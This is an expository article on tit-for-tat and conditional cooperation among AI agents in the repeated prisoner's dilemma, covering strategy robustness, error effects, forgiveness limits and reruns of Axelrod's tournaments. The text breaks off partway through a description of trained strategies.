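# Tit-for-tat and conditional cooperation among AI agents: how they hold up against adaptive, disguised and threshold-exploiting defectors

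## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and conditional cooperation

Tit-for-tat is a rule for dealing with the same partner repeatedly, in which an agent cooperates at the first meeting and then does whatever the partner did last. It is the best-known case of conditional cooperation, where an agent's cooperation depends on what its partner has done, what its partner has said, or how its partner works. Researchers usually study such rules using the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it, with a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Biologists and social scientists used the game as a model of why self-interested parties ever help each other.

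Language-model agents already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026). An agent doing this work may meet partners who figure out its rule for cooperating, disguise their next move, or cheat only as much as it tolerates.

### One round and many

In each round, each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Two cooperators get the reward R = 3 each, and two defectors get the punishment P = 1 each. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the temptation T = 5 and leaves the cooperator with the sucker's payoff, S = 0.

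| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for the agent, 5 for the partner |
| **Agent defects** | 5 for the agent, 0 for the partner | 1 for each |

Suppose the game happens only once. If the partner cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the partner defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defection is better either way, and an agent needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Two agents who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. (They couldn't do better still by taking turns at exploiting each other, since that averages 2.5 a round.)

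Repetition changes the incentive to defect because the partner can react. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points in that round. If the partner then stops cooperating for good, the defector earns 1 point in each later round instead of 3. The first of those rounds cancels the gain, and the second leaves the defector worse off than if it had kept cooperating. Whether this deters defection depends on how many more rounds the players expect.

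Repetition stops sustaining cooperation when both players know which round is last. Nothing follows that round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then influence the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by leaving the end open and fixing a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that another round follows the present one. A match then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the computer tournaments around 1980 that made tit-for-tat famous. For the second, he announced a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move, which makes δ about 0.9965, with a median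 length of 200 moves and a mean of 289.

### The standard rules

A strategy can use the whole history of both players' moves to set its probability of cooperating. Much of the theory needs only memory-one strategies, which look only at the last round. That round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities and a first move describe such a strategy completely. The table follows the notation of Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, and takes grim trigger's four probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the column headings, the agent's own move comes first.

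| Strategy | First move | After C, C (got 3) | After C, D (got 0) | After D, C (got 5) | After D, D (got 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with a fixed probability q, so that one accidental defection doesn't echo back and forth between two retaliators. Per Molander worked out in 1985 how large q can safely be: as large as possible without letting stingier rules score better against it than tit-for-tat does. The formula is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here means the smaller of 1/3 and 1/2. So q is one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, which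 looks like a slip, since its own formula yields a third.)

Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. In the four-number version, it also defects forever after a defection of its own, even an accidental one.

Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. Nowak and Sigmund reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). An obvious weakness is that it cooperates every second round against a partner who always defects, so it averages half a point per round, while tit-for-tat earns 1 in every round after the first.

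### Six rounds, three partners

Here is tit-for-tat against a copy of itself, always defect, and an alternator, which cooperates and defects in turn regardless of what its partner does.

| Partner | Tit-for-tat's moves | Partner's moves | Tit-for-tat's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 18 | 18 |
| Always defect | C D D D D D | D D D D D D | 5 | 10 |
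| Alternator | C C D C D C | C D C D C D | 13 | 18 |

Tit-for-tat loses only the first round against an opponent that always defects. The defector finishes ahead but scores 10 points, while a cooperator would have scored 18.

The alternator's 18 equals the score for full cooperation only because the game stops at round six, before tit-for-tat can answer the last defection. Over 100 rounds the alternator would collect 253 points, against 300 for a steady cooperator.

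### From matches to populations

Tit-for-tat didn't outscore its partner in any of those matches. It can still come first in a round-robin tournament, where every strategy plays every other (here also a copy of itself) and the totals decide. With the same three strategies and six-round matches:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against alternator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 18 | 5 | 13 | 36 |
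| Always defect | 10 | 6 | 18 | 34 |
| Alternator | 18 | 3 | 12 | 33 |

If always cooperate replaces the alternator, however, the order changes. Always defect scores 30 points against always cooperate and wins with 46, ahead of tit-for-tat on 41 and always cooperate on 36. Tournament results always depend on which strategies enter, and this matters for nearly everything people have claimed about tit-for-tat's strengths.

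In an evolutionary model, the mix of strategies changes from one generation to the next. In the simplest version, strategies reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, so a strategy's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its score and divided by the average score. If the three strategies in the table start with a third each, the next generation has about 35% tit-for-tat, 33% always defect and 32% alternators. Then everyone plays again, with fewer alternators for the defectors to exploit.

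That model leaves out luck, which matters a lot in small populations. The Moran process includes it, and *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps. Every agent plays a match against every other. One agent becomes a parent, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and a copy of it replaces an agent drawn at random. This repeats until all the agents use the same strategy. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the whole population. For a single newcomer with no advantage or handicap in a population of N, that chance is 1/N, so a higher probability means that selection favors the newcomer.

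For concreteness, take twelve agents playing six-round matches, eleven of whom always defect while one plays tit-for-tat. The lone tit-for-tat player averages 5 points a match and the defectors about 6.4, so at first selection works against it. But if luck carries it to three copies, those copies average 7.4 against the defectors' 7.1, because they now have one another to cooperate with, and from there the odds favour them. Write γⱼ for the defectors' average payoff divided by the tit-for-tat players' when there are j of the latter. The newcomer's fixation probability is then

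1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₁₁),

which comes to 11.1%, against a neutral value of 8.3%. A single defector among eleven tit-for-tat players takes over only 0.9% of the time.

### Programs, trained policies and language models

The agents in these matches can be quite different sorts of thing, and the differences affect what an opponent can find out about them.

The oldest kind of agent is a hand-written program. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran entries running again. Each entry is a function that receives the partner's previous move, the turn number, both scores, a random number and its own previous move, and returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. The tit-for-tat entry returns the partner's previous move and ignores the other inputs.

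An algorithm, rather than a programmer, finds the rule that a trained policy follows. The programmer chooses an adjustable structure, such as a neural network, a lookup table or a finite-state machine, and the algorithm varies its parameters over many generations and keeps the versions that do best. The result can surprise the people who set it up. In a 2017 study of the Moran process, Knight and colleagues trained a sixteen-state machine that developed a handshake they hadn't programmed. It opened every match with C, C, D and afterwards cooperated only with partners who had opened the same way.

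Language models can take part in the game in two ways. A model can choose each move itself after reading an account of the game so far. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of this type with five open-source models, in which some matches had a fixed partner and others a partner who changed between rounds. All five models cooperated at rates different from those of human players. A model can also write a strategy that is then played without it. Zúñiga Bolívar asked models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in plain language, had the same models turn them into Python code, and ran the code in 1,000-round matches and a Moran process with twelve agents. One reason for this approach is that earlier research had found models unreliable at picking individual moves. But findings about the code don't necessarily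 apply to a model that picks its own moves, because the text it reads each round might persuade it to play differently, and a Python strategy can't be persuaded.

### Partners who look for the weak spot

An adaptive defector learns or infers its partner's rule and defects when doing so raises its own score. Adaptive Pavlov, which won one of the tournaments held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, is a mild example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it plays tit-for-tat for six rounds, uses its partner's moves to guess which familiar strategy the partner is following, and then plays the best response to that strategy. The best response to a partner that moves at random, for instance, is to defect every time.

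An obfuscating agent makes its intentions or decision rule hard to read through its moves, words or code. A team from the University of Southampton won another of the anniversary tournaments by submitting over half of the 223 accepted entries. The team's programs recognised one another by a short coded sequence of opening moves, after which one cooperated in every round while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. An opponent from outside the team had no way of telling what the few odd opening moves were for.

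The remaining adversary exploits conditional cooperators that tolerate defection up to a fixed limit. A partner who knows the limit can defect right up to it. Danny Champion's entry in Axelrod's second tournament had such a limit. Knight and colleagues report that, after its first 25 moves, the program defects only if the partner has just defected, the partner's overall cooperation rate is below 60%, and a random draw comes out above that rate. So a partner who cooperates for 25 moves, and then in three of every five rounds, is never punished. In the later phase, the partner averages 3.8 points a round and Champion's program averages 1.8. The program still finished second in that tournament, so a loophole like this may do very little harm until somebody looks for it.

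### What it means for a rule to hold up

People call a strategy robust for several different reasons, and a rule can be robust in one sense and hopeless in another.

Ideally, no partner can exploit the agent by averaging more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation at its expense while it keeps cooperating. Murase and Baek use a stricter condition called defensibility, which requires that the agent's long-run average never fall below its partner's, whatever the partner does. This is stricter because two players can't earn more than 6 points a round between them, so a partner who never gets ahead never averages more than 3. Always defect is defensible, and tit-for-tat is too, as long as nobody makes mistakes.

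Murase and Baek call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no newcomer has more than a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. A strategy that nobody can exploit may still be gradually replaced. Among error-free tit-for-tat players, for example, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are many of them, defectors can easily exploit the population. Strategies that never let a partner get ahead tend to resist invasion in small populations, while generous strategies that share the gains of cooperation tend to resist it in large ones.

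Another test is whether a rule still cooperates with partners who deserve it, including a well-meaning partner who has just made a mistake. Always defect fails this test completely. Murase and Baek's version, efficiency, requires two copies of the strategy to cooperate practically all the time when errors are rare but not absent. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift pass, but ordinary tit-for-tat fails because a single mistake sets off a long run of alternating retaliation.

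Efficiency and defensibility are very hard to combine because a player has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without being able to tell them apart. Murase and Baek examined the 65,536 deterministic strategies based on the previous two rounds and found that 7,639 were efficient and 2,144 were defensible, but only eight were both. No deterministic strategy based on only the previous round was both.

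## What tit-for-tat guarantees and what it does not

### When cooperating is the best reply

A partner that knows it is facing tit-for-tat can easily work out its best response. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the partner's last move, so the partner faces only two situations, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. The partner therefore loses nothing by settling on one move for each situation. Since tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, this leaves three plans: cooperate every time, defect every time, or alternate, starting with defection.

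| Partner's plan | Expected total | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − δ) | 6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 6 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − δ²) | 6.67 | 7.81 | 26.3 |

The first total equals the second when δ is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2. Above that, permanent defection scores less than cooperating. The first total equals the third when δ is (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Cooperating is the best reply only when δ reaches both values, so here δ must be at least 2/3, which means matches must average at least three rounds.

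The alternator is harder to deter because it accepts a 0 to get tit-for-tat cooperating again, and then collects another 5. It's easy to overlook because tit-for-tat is usually introduced by comparing it with permanent defection. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) introduces it this way. At δ = 0.6, tit-for-tat deters permanent defection, but a partner who alternates still does better than one who cooperates. Other payoffs can change this. In the donation game, a common version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b, tit-for-tat deters permanent defection and alternation under the same condition, δ ≥ c/b.

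None of this helps if the partner knows which round is last. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that the best reply to tit-for-tat is then to cooperate until the final round and defect in it. It also argues that tit-for-tat can still be an equilibrium (a best reply to itself) if using memory lowers a player's payoff, since a player has to count rounds to know when the last one has come. This looks like weak protection for software agents, because counting rounds takes them almost no memory.

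### Never more than five points behind

If nobody makes errors, tit-for-tat can't lose a match to any partner by more than 5 points, however long the match. It falls behind only in a round where it cooperates and the partner defects, which puts the partner 5 points ahead. It then keeps defecting until the partner cooperates. In that round tit-for-tat gets 5 points and the partner gets 0, which erases the partner's lead before it can gain another. The final gap is therefore T − S = 5 points if the partner's last move was a defection, and zero if it was a cooperation.

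Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) asked in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* which other games have this property. They imagined an opponent who is infinitely patient, never makes mistakes and knows the imitator's rule and opening move. They call a rule essentially unbeatable if this opponent's total lead, over any number of rounds, can never exceed the largest payoff difference possible in a single round.

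Tit-for-tat meets that standard if and only if the game is an exact potential game. For symmetric two-player games, this means each action can be given a score so that the payoff gap in any round equals the difference between the two players' scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection scores 5 and cooperation 0. After the first round, tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous action, so over the whole game all the scores cancel except those for the partner's last action and tit-for-tat's first. Every symmetric game with two actions qualifies, and so do some standard models of public goods, shared resources and competition between two firms.

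*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that in potential games tit-for-tat makes the two players' long-run average payoffs equal. Rock-paper-scissors is not a potential game, and an opponent there can exploit tit-for-tat without limit by playing whatever beats its own last move, which tit-for-tat is about to copy. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) use the equality to prove that no partner can profit from defecting against tit-for-tat in an endless match with no discounting, because neither player can average more than half of the 6 points a round available to the pair.

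More sophisticated learners often lack this protection. Duersch and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns what its opponent usually does and plays the best reply. In games where committing first is an advantage, the opponent can keep repeating the action it would commit to until the learner gives in. The learner then falls further behind every round.

The guarantee also depends on whom the agent copies. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) studies two groups playing the same game in parallel, where an agent copies its "friend", the player in its own role in the other group. Imitation guarantees that the agent does no worse than its friend only if each action gives the same payoff whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition. If the agent and its friend both cooperate, but only the friend's partner cooperates back, the friend gets 3 and the agent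 gets 0, and copying doesn't correct the difference.

Errors also remove the five-point bound. Each time tit-for-tat cooperates by accident against a permanent defector, it falls another 5 points behind and cannot catch up. If 1% of its moves go wrong, the gap grows by about 5 points every hundred rounds.

### Losing matches and earning more

An unbeatable strategy can still score poorly. Grim trigger and always defect are both unbeatable in Duersch and colleagues' sense, but two players who always defect earn only 1 point each per round.

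In a population, an agent's success depends on its average over all the partners it meets. Suppose δ = 0.9, so that matches last ten rounds on average, and suppose agents meet at random in a large population. The expected totals per match are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else defects, a tit-for-tat player expects 30x + 9(1 − x) per match and a defector expects 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat scores higher once 17x > 1, so it needs just over 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. At 10%, tit-for-tat players average 11.1 a match and defectors average 10.4. Tit-for-tat comes out ahead even though it loses nine matches out of ten and wins none, because it scores 30 in the tenth, against another tit-for-tat player, and a defector never scores more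 than 14.

Below a share of 1/17, defectors score higher, so a lone tit-for-tat player needs luck, or some tendency to meet other tit-for-tat players, for the strategy to spread. For these payoffs, the share it needs is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is a third of the population at δ = 2/3 and about half a percent at δ = 0.99.

The calculation assumes that strategies spread according to average earnings. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) models players who remember much less when they decide whether to change strategy. When they consider only the last round of a single match, they evolve to be less generous and tend to cooperate less. But remembering two or three outcomes is enough to sustain cooperation, so the usual assumption may be less demanding than it looks.

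### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

The conditions on δ ensure that no newcomer earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat earns against itself. But unconditional cooperators earn the same if nobody makes errors, so their share of the population rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift.

Unconditional cooperators do no harm in a tit-for-tat population until a defector appears. With δ = 0.9, a defector scores 50 points against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a tit-for-tat player, while the residents score 30 against one another. If unconditional cooperators make up a share c of the population, a rare defector outscores the residents when 50c + 14(1 − c) > 30, or c > 4/9. The unconditional cooperators then die out fastest because they score nothing against defectors. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 1/17 of the population once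 the unconditional cooperators are gone, they can recover, and the process can start again.

García and van Veelen call this route an indirect invasion, because the defectors could get in only after the cooperators had. They report that when matches are long enough, no strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can resist every indirect invasion. For any equilibrium, some newcomer does equally well and makes it possible for a second newcomer to do better. This holds regardless of a strategy's memory or sophistication, so making agents smarter won't remove the problem.

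How much this matters in practice depends on how long a population takes to find the way out, which the theorem does not specify. García and van Veelen argue that how new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than the agents' sophistication does. Simulations do show the cycles. In one by Axelrod with 20 agents and at most 150 generations, cooperation collapsed into defection, and reciprocal strategies later replaced the defectors. Other studies stopped too early to show whether cooperation lasted. García and van Veelen make this point about David Fogel's runs of up to 1,000 generations, in which he reported that cooperation emerged among defectors.

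### What one mistake does

Tit-for-tat's other weakness shows up when it plays against a copy of itself and one of them slips. Here agent A means to cooperate in round 2 but defects:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | C | D (slip) | C | D | C | D |
| Agent B | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Each agent is now punishing the other for the last punishment. They take turns getting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 a round each, until one of them slips again. Mutual cooperation returns if the agent due to defect cooperates by accident. If the agent due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until another slip restarts the alternation.

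So the pair moves among mutual cooperation, mutual defection and alternation, and each pattern lasts until the next slip. A slip during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, and a slip during alternation leads to either of the other two equally often. In the long run, the pair spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns. The average payoff is 2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both agents chose each move by tossing a coin.

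Rarer errors delay the decline but don't raise that average. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) explains that a pair stays in any one pattern for a time proportional to 1/e, where e is the chance of an error. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the expected payoff is still 2.90 in round 10, but 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. An agent can probably ignore the problem in ten-round matches, but not when it deals with the same partner hundreds of times.

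Errors also make the drift problem worse. An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, so its matches with tit-for-tat recover right after a slip and it averages close to 3 points, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. In long matches with occasional errors, selection therefore favors unconditional cooperators, and they can spread without luck. *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) found that errors can have the opposite effect under norms that also punish cooperating with agents in bad standing, where occasional mistakes help to keep invaders out.

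### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the chain of retaliation by forgiving each defection with probability q. With q = 1/3, an accidental defection sets off two more on average instead of an indefinite series. At a 1% error rate, two generous players average 2.97 points a round in the long run.

A partner can take advantage of this, including by passing off deliberate defections as errors, so q has to stay within Molander's limit of one third. The limit is easy to derive from a result by Glynatsi and colleagues, who prove that, against a rule that reacts only to the last move, no strategy does better in an endless match than the best of these three: always cooperate, always defect, and alternate between the two.

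- A permanent defector gets 5 points when the generous player forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This exceeds 3 when q is above 1/2.
- An alternator gets 5 in the rounds where it defects, because its previous move was a cooperation. In the rounds where it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability q and otherwise 0. Its average is (5 + 3q)/2, which exceeds 3 when q is above 1/3.

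The smaller value applies. At q = 0.4, for example, an alternator averages 3.1 points a round, while a permanent defector gets 2.6. The same limit follows from the payoffs of a single defection. The defector gains 2 points, then loses 3 if its partner defects when it returns to cooperation, so punishment has to follow at least two times in three.

That limit applies to endless matches. When δ is below 1, some matches end before a defection is punished, and the limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). It is 26% at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero at δ = 2/3, where even ordinary tit-for-tat only just deters an alternator.

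Keeping generosity under the limit prevents defection from being the best reply, but it doesn't restore the five-point bound. With q = 1/3, a permanent defector averages 2.33 points a round and the generous player 0.67, so the gap grows for as long as the match lasts. A generous strategy also has more trouble getting established among defectors. With δ = 0.9 and q = 1/4, generous tit-for-tat must make up about 32% of the population before it earns more than always defect, compared with 6% for ordinary tit-for-tat. This suggests that stricter players could establish cooperation and more forgiving ones could take over afterwards. García and van Veelen cite simulations by Nowak and Sigmund in which tit-for-tat did help cooperation get started in mixed populations.

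Strategies that remember more rounds can punish a defection more gently in each round. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out the conditions for strategies that react to the partner's last two or three moves. With the payoffs used here, a rule with a two-round memory can forgive an isolated defection with an average probability of up to 2/3 in each of the next two rounds. The expected punishment is the same as before, but it is spread over two rounds. Further conditions apply for partners who defect more often.

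In one set of evolutionary simulations of the donation game, longer memory raised cooperation only for strategies that considered when the partner had defected. It made almost no difference for strategies that only counted defections, although these can sustain cooperation once everybody uses them.

Yi and colleagues propose a deterministic remedy. Their agent normally plays tit-for-tat, but after its own slip it does the opposite of its partner's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once mutual cooperation is back or the partner has defected twice in a row while the agent cooperated. Suppose agent A defects by mistake against B, a copy of itself. Both defect in the next round, then A cooperates while B defects, and after that both cooperate. Over the three rounds starting with the mistake, each agent gets 6 points instead of 9, so A gains no advantage over B.

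This rule was one of only four deterministic strategies with a two-round memory that met all three requirements. Two of the requirements match Murase and Baek's efficiency and defensibility. The third is that the rule must exploit unconditional cooperators, to stop them from drifting into the population. If the agent defects by mistake against a partner who always cooperates, it keeps defecting and collects 5 points a round. This prevents the drift, but a designer might reasonably not want an agent that treats its most generous partners this way. The agent also has to know when it has made an error, which it can't do if the partner misread its move.

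### Which last-move rules are equilibria

Tit-for-tat and its generous version react only to the partner's last move. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, describe all the symmetric equilibria among rules of this kind, for additive games with any finite number of actions. In an additive game, each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on the other's. The donation game is additive, but the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

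They found one class of equilibrium for each set of actions that a rule can use when it plays against itself. With only cooperation and defection available, there are three. In the donation game, the conditions depend on how much more likely the rule is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. A rule that opens with cooperation and always returns it is an equilibrium if this difference is at least c/b, and a rule that opens with defection and always returns it is an equilibrium if the difference is at most c/b. When the difference is exactly c/b, a partner gets the same payoff whatever it does, so any rule with that difference is an equilibrium.

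A rule can be an equilibrium without becoming common. Lesigang and colleagues simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies and occasionally tried random ones, in a donation game with an extra, moderately cooperative action. When full cooperation brought only slightly more benefit than moderate cooperation, rules that settled on moderate cooperation were the most common. As the benefit of full cooperation grew, fully cooperative rules replaced them. At one of the higher benefits they tested, newcomers invaded both kinds about equally often, but the fully cooperative rules were much more common, partly because random experimentation produced them more easily. Rules that gave every partner the same payoff were the easiest to invade.

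## Tit-for-tat in tournaments of written and trained programs

Being a best reply to itself helps a rule most when nearly everyone uses that rule. In a mixed field, such as those in Axelrod's tournaments, its score depends on rules that other people wrote, often to beat one another.

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to the first tournament, and fourteen did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit-for-tat, the simplest entry. Axelrod then circulated the results and asked for new programs. Axelrod (1984) recalls in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that he received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and that some were attempts to improve on tit-for-tat. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

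### Running the second tournament again

The final code that ran the second tournament is lost, though the programs entered in it survive. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. The published report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but Knight and colleagues inferred from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times, because many entries make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once.

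Tit-for-tat, Axelrod's original winner, came first in about 63% of the reruns, averaging 2.88 points a round. Otto Borufsen's entry (function name k42r) came first in about 31% and averaged 2.86. Different random numbers would therefore have given Axelrod another winner more than a third of the time. Most entries finished within three places of their original rank. Champion fell furthest, from second to twelfth, after Knight and colleagues fixed a counter that could carry over from one match to the next.

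Borufsen's program, k42r, plays tit-for-tat with a few added rules. After three mutual defections in a row, it cooperates once. After three rounds of alternating retaliation, it replaces its next defection with cooperation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the partner seems to be moving at random or hardly ever cooperates, and if so it defects for the next 25. Unlike two tit-for-tat players, two copies of k42r recover from a slip after four rounds, each losing 2 points.

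These repairs were rarely needed in the 1980 tournament. Entries cooperated 75% of the time on average, and the best ones almost always cooperated with each other. The entrants had read that tit-for-tat won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

### Tester and Tranquilizer

Some entrants tried to exploit lenient partners instead. David Gladstein's Tester defects in the first round to see how its partner responds. If the partner ever defects, Tester cooperates once as an apology and then plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then alternates between defection and cooperation. The moves below follow the rules in *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, part of the open-source Axelrod library of strategies, and show Tester's first eight rounds against tit-for-tat and against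 tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row.

| Partner | Tester's moves | Partner's moves | Tester's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C C C C C | C D C C C C C C | 23 | 23 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D C C D C D C D | C C C C C C C C | 32 | 12 |

Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, Tester responds by cooperating, and each finishes 1 point below what full cooperation would have earned. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, which Tester never makes, so Tester exploits it for the whole match.

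William Adams's entry, which finished fifth in 1980, falls between these cases. It ignores Tester's first four defections and retaliates only after the fifth. In the library's version, the two programs settle into cooperation after round 14. By then, Adams's program has 16 points fewer than full cooperation would have given it, and Tester has 4 more.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer starts out cooperating and probes later. While it is averaging at least 2.25 points a round, it works like this:

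1. It defects at random, with a chance that starts near zero and rises to about 5% a round.
2. It always cooperates in the round after such a defection, and records what it earns there. A partner who retaliates leaves it with 0, and a partner who lets the defection pass gives it 3.
3. The higher the average of those records, the more often it defects. One unpunished defection raises the chance from 5% to 15%, and a long run of them takes it towards 25%.
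4. If the partner has just defected, the chance goes up by another 25 percentage points.

Against tit-for-tat, the recorded average stays at zero, so Tranquilizer never becomes bolder. Each defection gains 2 points and then loses 3. Working through both programs' rules gives these long-run averages, in points per round:

| Partner | Tester | Partner of Tester | Tranquilizer | Partner of Tranquilizer |
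|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Neither program did well, with Tester finishing 46th and Tranquilizer 27th, but their effect on other entries mattered more. Axelrod found that an entry's scores against five opponents, including these two, predicted its overall average very well, and Knight and colleagues confirmed this with their own data (R² = 0.957). In their model, scoring one point less per round against Tranquilizer goes with an overall average 0.11 points lower, and the same shortfall against Tester goes with an average 0.06 lower. One opponent among 63 can directly account for only 0.016 of either drop, so scores against these two must also reflect how an entry did against others that exploited soft strategies.

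By this regression, playing tit-for-two-tats instead of tit-for-tat would lower the score by about 0.16 points a round, from 2.88 to 2.72, if the scores against the other three opponents stayed the same. A score of 2.72 would rank below fifteenth place.

### Changing the field

To test how more entrants might have changed the result, Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the Axelrod library and added every possible set of one to four to the original field, making nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Most of the remaining wins went to k42r. A single newcomer never won, and even with four, newcomers won less than 2% of the time. The test is fairly gentle, though, because four newcomers make up only 6% of the opponents.

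A larger addition, the strategies from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament, brought the field to 73. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, followed by k42r, generous tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat. Zero-determinant strategies impose a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Generous tit-for-tat forgave one defection in three (q = 0.33, almost exactly Molander's limit) and outscored plain tit-for-tat overall, even with Tester and Tranquilizer in the field. Only 0.022 points a round separated first place from fourth.

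Errors did more damage. When 1% of moves went wrong in the original field, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped to 28th. The new winner, which had finished 47th in 1980, cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than average, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair to the entrants, who might have built in more forgiveness if the rules had mentioned errors.

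A final tournament combined the original entries with the library's strategies, for a total of 272. Trained strategies took eleven of the top fifteen places, and the best original entry, k42r, came 16th.

| Field | Tit-for-tat's rank | k42r's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63, average of the reruns | 1 | 2 |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies (73) | 4 | 2 |
| Original 63, 1% errors | 28 | top 10 |
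| 272 strategies | 57 | 16 |
| 272 strategies, 1% errors | 70 | 25 |
| 272 strategies, 5% errors | 69 | 21 |

Some neglected entries from 1980 did very well in the large field when programs sometimes made errors, with the best coming fifth at a 1% error rate and third at 5%. Their extra rules had probably been of little use against opponents that mostly cooperated and never made errors.

### What the trained programs do differently

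Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain where the trained strategies came from. They started with several adjustable structures:

- A lookup table lists a move for each of 64 situations, defined by the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two and the program's own last two.
- A finite-state machine has up to sixteen internal states, and its current state and the partner's last move determine what it does next. A related type, the hidden Markov model, makes these steps random.
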